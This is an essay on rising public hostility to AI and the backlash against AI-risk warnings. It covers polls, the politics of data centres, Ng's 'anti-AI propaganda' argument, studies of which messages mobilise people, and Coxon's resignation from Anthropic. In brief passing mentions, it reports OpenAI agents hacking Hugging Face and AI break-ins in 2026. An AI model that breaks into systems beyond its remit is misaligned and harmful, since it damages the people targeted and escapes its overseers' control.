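Computer scientists signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence alongside artists, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. Much of the public now dislikes AI, mostly for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Opponents of regulation often treat safety researchers as part of a wider movement against AI, and some safety groups are trying to win that movement's support. Within the field, technical safety work seems to have kept most of the respect it gained after 2015.

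### What the public objects to

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in 2026 how AI would affect the country over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive effect, 42% a negative one, and 32% an equal mix. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 adults deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns.

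Data centres draw the most opposition. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites polls in which 77% of Americans worried about higher electricity prices and at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Three trackers found that opponents first became a majority in February and March 2026. That summer, New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts (Transformer, *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, 2026).

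These polls don't show that most people want to get rid of AI. Two thirds of Annenberg's respondents had used it at least a few times in the past month. Wanting slower progress is also a poor test of hostility to the field, because more than half the respondents in the newest survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the most advanced systems.

### Allies with different complaints

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed many researchers at the leading AI companies and has also followed their opponents. In June 2026, she described to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi a growing coalition of trade unions that fear for their members' work, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, and green groups that campaign against data centres. She said it also included people who don't want Washington to override state laws, artists who object to companies training models on their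 work without permission, and campaigners who fear extinction.

Safety researchers share some of these worries. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) reports that more than 200 people, including AI researchers, warned in July 2026 that governments and businesses must prepare immediately for economic upheaval. But most of the other groups could get what they want without making powerful AI systems easier to control.

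| Complaint | What might satisfy many opponents | What would still worry someone who fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A say in how employers use AI, and a share of the profits | An employer can treat its staff well and still run a system nobody can stop |
| Data centres | Lower bills, or a site somewhere else | The company trains the same model in another place |
| Children | Age limits and safer chatbots | The most capable agents do research and write software, and children hardly use them |
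| Art | Consent and payment | A model trained on licensed pictures can be just as dangerous |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to combine these causes in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would ban building new data centres until Congress passes further legislation. They called it a "reasonable pause" to protect humanity. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* says this kind of politics hasn't gone quite as people in AI safety had hoped. Someone who fears superintelligence might welcome any limit on computing power, but the ban would leave existing data centres running, and companies could build new ones abroad, perhaps under governments that care less about safety.

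The groups have more in common on oversight. Independent testing, incident reporting and transparency would help both a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about deception. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives the example of Britain's Online Safety Act. Campaigners began with harm to children, and Parliament eventually created a broad regulatory system that ministers can extend. The founder admits that the overlap with what advanced AI needs is the least proven part of the argument.

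### Ng's case against "anti-AI propaganda"

Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026) describes the same coalition as a threat to the public. Ng argued that some organisations survey people to find which messages will turn them against AI. Lobbyists and politicians then spread these messages, he wrote, along with companies that want to hinder competitors and individuals who want attention. He agreed that job losses, AI in warfare and children's welfare deserve serious treatment, but objected to campaigners who give one-sided accounts of them to benefit their own organisations.

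His main example of the damage was nuclear power. He wrote that oil companies had worked for years to make people afraid of it, and that overblown fears then held back construction. Air pollution from the power sources used instead, he said, caused millions of early deaths. He argued that if fear slows AI in the same way, people will lose medicines and other benefits without knowing what they missed.

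The comparison with nuclear power usefully shows that caution can kill people too. It explains less well why nuclear power lost public support, since accidents caused much of that loss, as Russell had told Zuckerberg. It also depends on the fears about AI being overblown, which is the point in dispute. Campaigners have a comparison of their own, between their opponents and oil companies. Waging Nonviolence (2025), for example, published an analysis that likens the technology industry's money and power to those of the fossil fuel industry.

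Ng also worried that a bad law in even one of the 50 states could stifle AI development across the country and perhaps the world. This is plausible, since a company that trains one model for everybody may have to follow the strictest rules anywhere. He therefore supported a White House proposal under which federal rules would override state laws that limit AI development.

As Ng describes the proposal, states would keep control of zoning, so a town could presumably still refuse a data centre. But a state might lose the power to require safety tests before a company trains a powerful model. The proposal would then restrict the laws that safety researchers want more than it would restrict opposition to data centres, the most popular form of opposition to AI.

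Ng has a stake in the outcome because he runs a fund that invests in AI companies, but he distinguished honest fear from propaganda more carefully than many critics do.

### The study Ng cited

Ng attributed his evidence about messages to "a UK group" and thanked the AI Panic blog for pointing it out. Reletter's page for *AI Panic* lists a post about the study *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*. The study is almost certainly a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements.

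According to the technology founder's post, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Jobs scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. The scores seem to be relative to the best-performing topic, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were moved. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harm that was happening now or that threatened someone they felt responsible for.

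Ng was therefore right that extinction did badly and the environment did well. His remark that job losses and harm to children motivate people is a better fit for the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children came top. The founder says the British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. In the American test, each person saw four of 18 messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. This method only compares messages with each other, so a message can come last even if it persuades many people.

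Ng's suspicion about the purpose of this research also has a basis. Social Change Lab called its funding request *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in Britain and the United States and share the results with campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". They hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. The founder said more bluntly that campaigners can use people who don't share their beliefs: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

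That is close to what Ng accuses them of. A campaigner who worries about superintelligence but talks about water bills because they test better is inconsistent by his standard. Nate Soares's complaint about softened warnings would also apply. But "anti-AI" doesn't describe the goal of this research very well. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition, which asked for AI to be regulated, and many company employees want that too.

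The founder supports the trial's result with a less convincing comparison. PauseAI, which campaigns over extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. The founder also cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, wrote that concern was holding steady at around 60%.

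Warnings of catastrophe may also work better at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moving on to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophe. Engagious found that this order worked with all four groups. Focus groups are small, but Hobbhahn learned a similar lesson from talking to academics, which was to begin with a problem people could already picture.

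### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In March, Ng wrote that warnings of extinction had largely failed and that "fortunately our community beat it back". On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post had 173 million views by September 25.

Coxon was 27. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had done pretraining research for a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, gives the same total and says that he worked at OpenAI first. He therefore spent less than three years at each company, and short accounts that mention only Anthropic make his time there sound longer than it was.

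The most widely read warning of the year came from Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows from huge amounts of data. He had therefore been doing capabilities research and had helped to build AI systems.

Several safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks also backed it. They criticised their employer's preparations while continuing to work there, which doesn't fit the idea that safety staff are either loyal publicists or enemies of the company.

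Others rejected the forecast without treating the warning as an attack on AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, though his title suggests he didn't think this excused the companies. Gary Marcus denied that AI was going to kill everyone but welcomed Coxon's post for what it showed about opinion inside the laboratories.

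Lichtenberg asked why Coxon's resignation spread so much further than earlier ones. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, whose argument was not obviously new. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive. The number of views is not evidence about the danger because, as he adds, repetition can make both true and false claims seem more plausible.

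If he is right about data centres, the warning reached much of its audience through the wider movement. The movement also made it easier for opponents to treat everyone who warned about AI as part of one campaign.

### Who amplified the backlash

Within days, many accounts on X were attacking Coxon and others who warn about AI, calling them doomers and woke and linking them to effective altruism. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

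In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. He found that some of the most active accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future.

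Tyler Johnston is on one side of this dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies over safety. His evidence supports the claim that people with an interest in avoiding regulation amplified the backlash. The evidence that anyone coordinated it is much weaker, because people who dislike the same news will post about it in the same week anyway. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and by some on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype.

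His categories combine insults, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", with ordinary disagreement. The argument that existing liability laws can serve in place of new regulation, for example, is a normal position in a policy debate, even when a lobbyist holds it. Without a similar analysis of the accounts that praised Coxon, it is also hard to tell whether the backlash was unusually organised.

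The critics have their own evidence about money and organisation, and Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips learned to spread the warning that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC (an American fund that can spend unlimited amounts on election campaigns) that supports AI safety. The technology founder reports that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a related group, Public First Action.

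The same post gives a figure of $125 million for the super PAC aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, more than six times Anthropic's gift. Two funds don't represent all spending on either side, but they make it hard to claim that only the warnings have rich backers.

"Anti-AI" is also a strange label for the groups that Anthropic funds. Some critics avoid this problem by saying that the warnings entrench Anthropic and OpenAI, a version of the claim that talk of extinction is marketing. Others say that the warnings serve a left-wing or globalist agenda. A campaign could do both, but evidence that a large company paid for it doesn't show that the left is behind it.

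### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum had foreseen something like this backlash in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018), which examined how people might promote doubt about superintelligence for purposes other than finding the truth. He thought most of the scepticism he saw at the time was honest. But he expected large companies to have a strong financial reason to play down the danger and so avoid regulation, as companies had done with tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals.

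Baum also expected the tactic to work well. The evidence about superintelligence is uncertain, so a demand for more proof always sounds reasonable. Many people also sincerely doubt the danger, and a company can give them more publicity without having to pay anyone to lie.

The events of September 2026 fit part of his account. Investors and political groups with a stake in light regulation repeated sceptical arguments just as lawmakers began to listen to the warnings. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

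Industry leaders have responded differently to the warnings. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed developing the means to pace frontier AI, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called warnings of human extinction nonsense. The first three differ from tobacco executives, who did not generally ask for help in slowing cigarette sales. Some of the hostility came from the government, which may care more about competition with China than about any company's profits.

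Doubting warnings about AI risk can also hurt a person's standing in policy discussions. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety debate needs AI skeptics*, an artist who works with AI's glitches writes that people in these discussions apologise for sounding sceptical, and seem to gain credibility by insisting that they aren't.

Baum's definition depends on purpose, so it also applies to the warnings. A campaigner who exaggerates a danger to get a law passed is using fear as a political tool, even if the law is good.

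### Pinker and Alexander

The quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in October 2026 shows how hard it had become to separate arguments from accusations. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has long doubted the warnings about AI risk. Alexander, irritated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that such debates are confrontational and do little to find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence, denied making personal attacks, and set out four arguments.

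In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with Pinker about debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law barred him from proposing a duel. In 2015, he had argued that the field was not divided into two hostile camps.

He did answer Pinker's arguments. Pinker's first argument was that the warnings treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase until a machine knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

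Alexander replied that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He noted that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that easily, and by the time of Alexander's letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no reason for it to do so just below human ability.

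This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to stop improving, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments. A very intelligent system might still need years of laboratory work to design a new weapon, which would give people time to notice. But a system can do serious harm without discovering anything new, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. A reader could also accept everything Alexander says about intelligence and still doubt that a very intelligent system would resist correction.

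Neither man is an AI researcher, so their quarrel is poor evidence of how people in the field feel. It does show that two well-known people, one sceptical of AI risk and the other worried about it, could each feel that the other side had treated people unfairly while they were still exchanging real arguments.

### "Doomer" as an insult

Sun's interviews give a better view of Silicon Valley. According to Qureshi's summary, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label a person can have there. It suggests a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution, much as "Luddite" did when ITIF used it in 2015. People gain status by building something disruptive, and some start-ups advertise that they will replace all human labour or help customers cheat.

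Sun thinks the label does the most harm by influencing which careers young people choose. Few people have the skills to build advanced AI, so it matters a lot whether they work on safety or capabilities, and a student who wants to look like a serious builder may avoid anything that sounds cautious. She said the word has been "an extremely effective insult" in Washington.

Technical safety researchers seem less likely to be seen as part of a movement against AI, partly because Hinton and other pioneers have supported the warnings. That label is mainly applied to people who want to slow AI down or regulate it. A researcher who studies how a model reaches its answers can have a respectable career without taking a position on slowing or regulating AI. The 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems* sought roughly this outcome, though it gives researchers a reason to stay quiet about policy.

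Sun relies on private conversations and does not count how many people use the word or avoid jobs because of it. Evidently not everyone stayed silent because of the label, since more than a thousand people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though many withheld their names.

She also met influential people in AI who did not much care whether humans stay in control. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this belief is common in the laboratories. But someone who holds it may agree with a warning about losing control and still find it unwelcome because he thinks the outcome is good, not because of money or his career.

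Association with the wider movement has also become riskier. Somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and somebody fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Sun links such attacks to anger at corporate power and to the lack of unions or other institutions through which office workers could bargain over AI. A safety researcher who condemns the violence may still find that colleagues are warier of anyone who criticises the industry. Geoffrey Miller ruled out violence when he proposed shaming AI researchers, but researchers who feel threatened may not distinguish nonviolent critics from violent ones.

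### Choosing a name

Safety groups have responded by describing what they support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported on a new open letter in favour of "pro-human" values. Engagious talks about "guardrails", and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* chose a milder word than "pause". The founder who wants to organise the public over data centres identifies as a builder and denies protesting against AI in the abstract.

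The companies use similar language. OpenAI's charter promises AI that benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic describes its mission as humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the laboratories are in "full panic" over public dislike of AI and don't know how to demonstrate its benefits. After a discussion with AI executives, Sun concluded that advertising would not help and that people would need to see real medical advances or a share of the wealth. She said that when executives promise to cure cancer, people ask where the cure is.

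A friendlier name can correct the false impression that a researcher who wants better tests and supports most AI development is against AI. But it can't remove a real conflict between researchers' interests. A safety researcher who supports a national ban on new data centres will have trouble persuading a colleague whose next project needs a new data centre that they are on the same side, whatever the ban is called.
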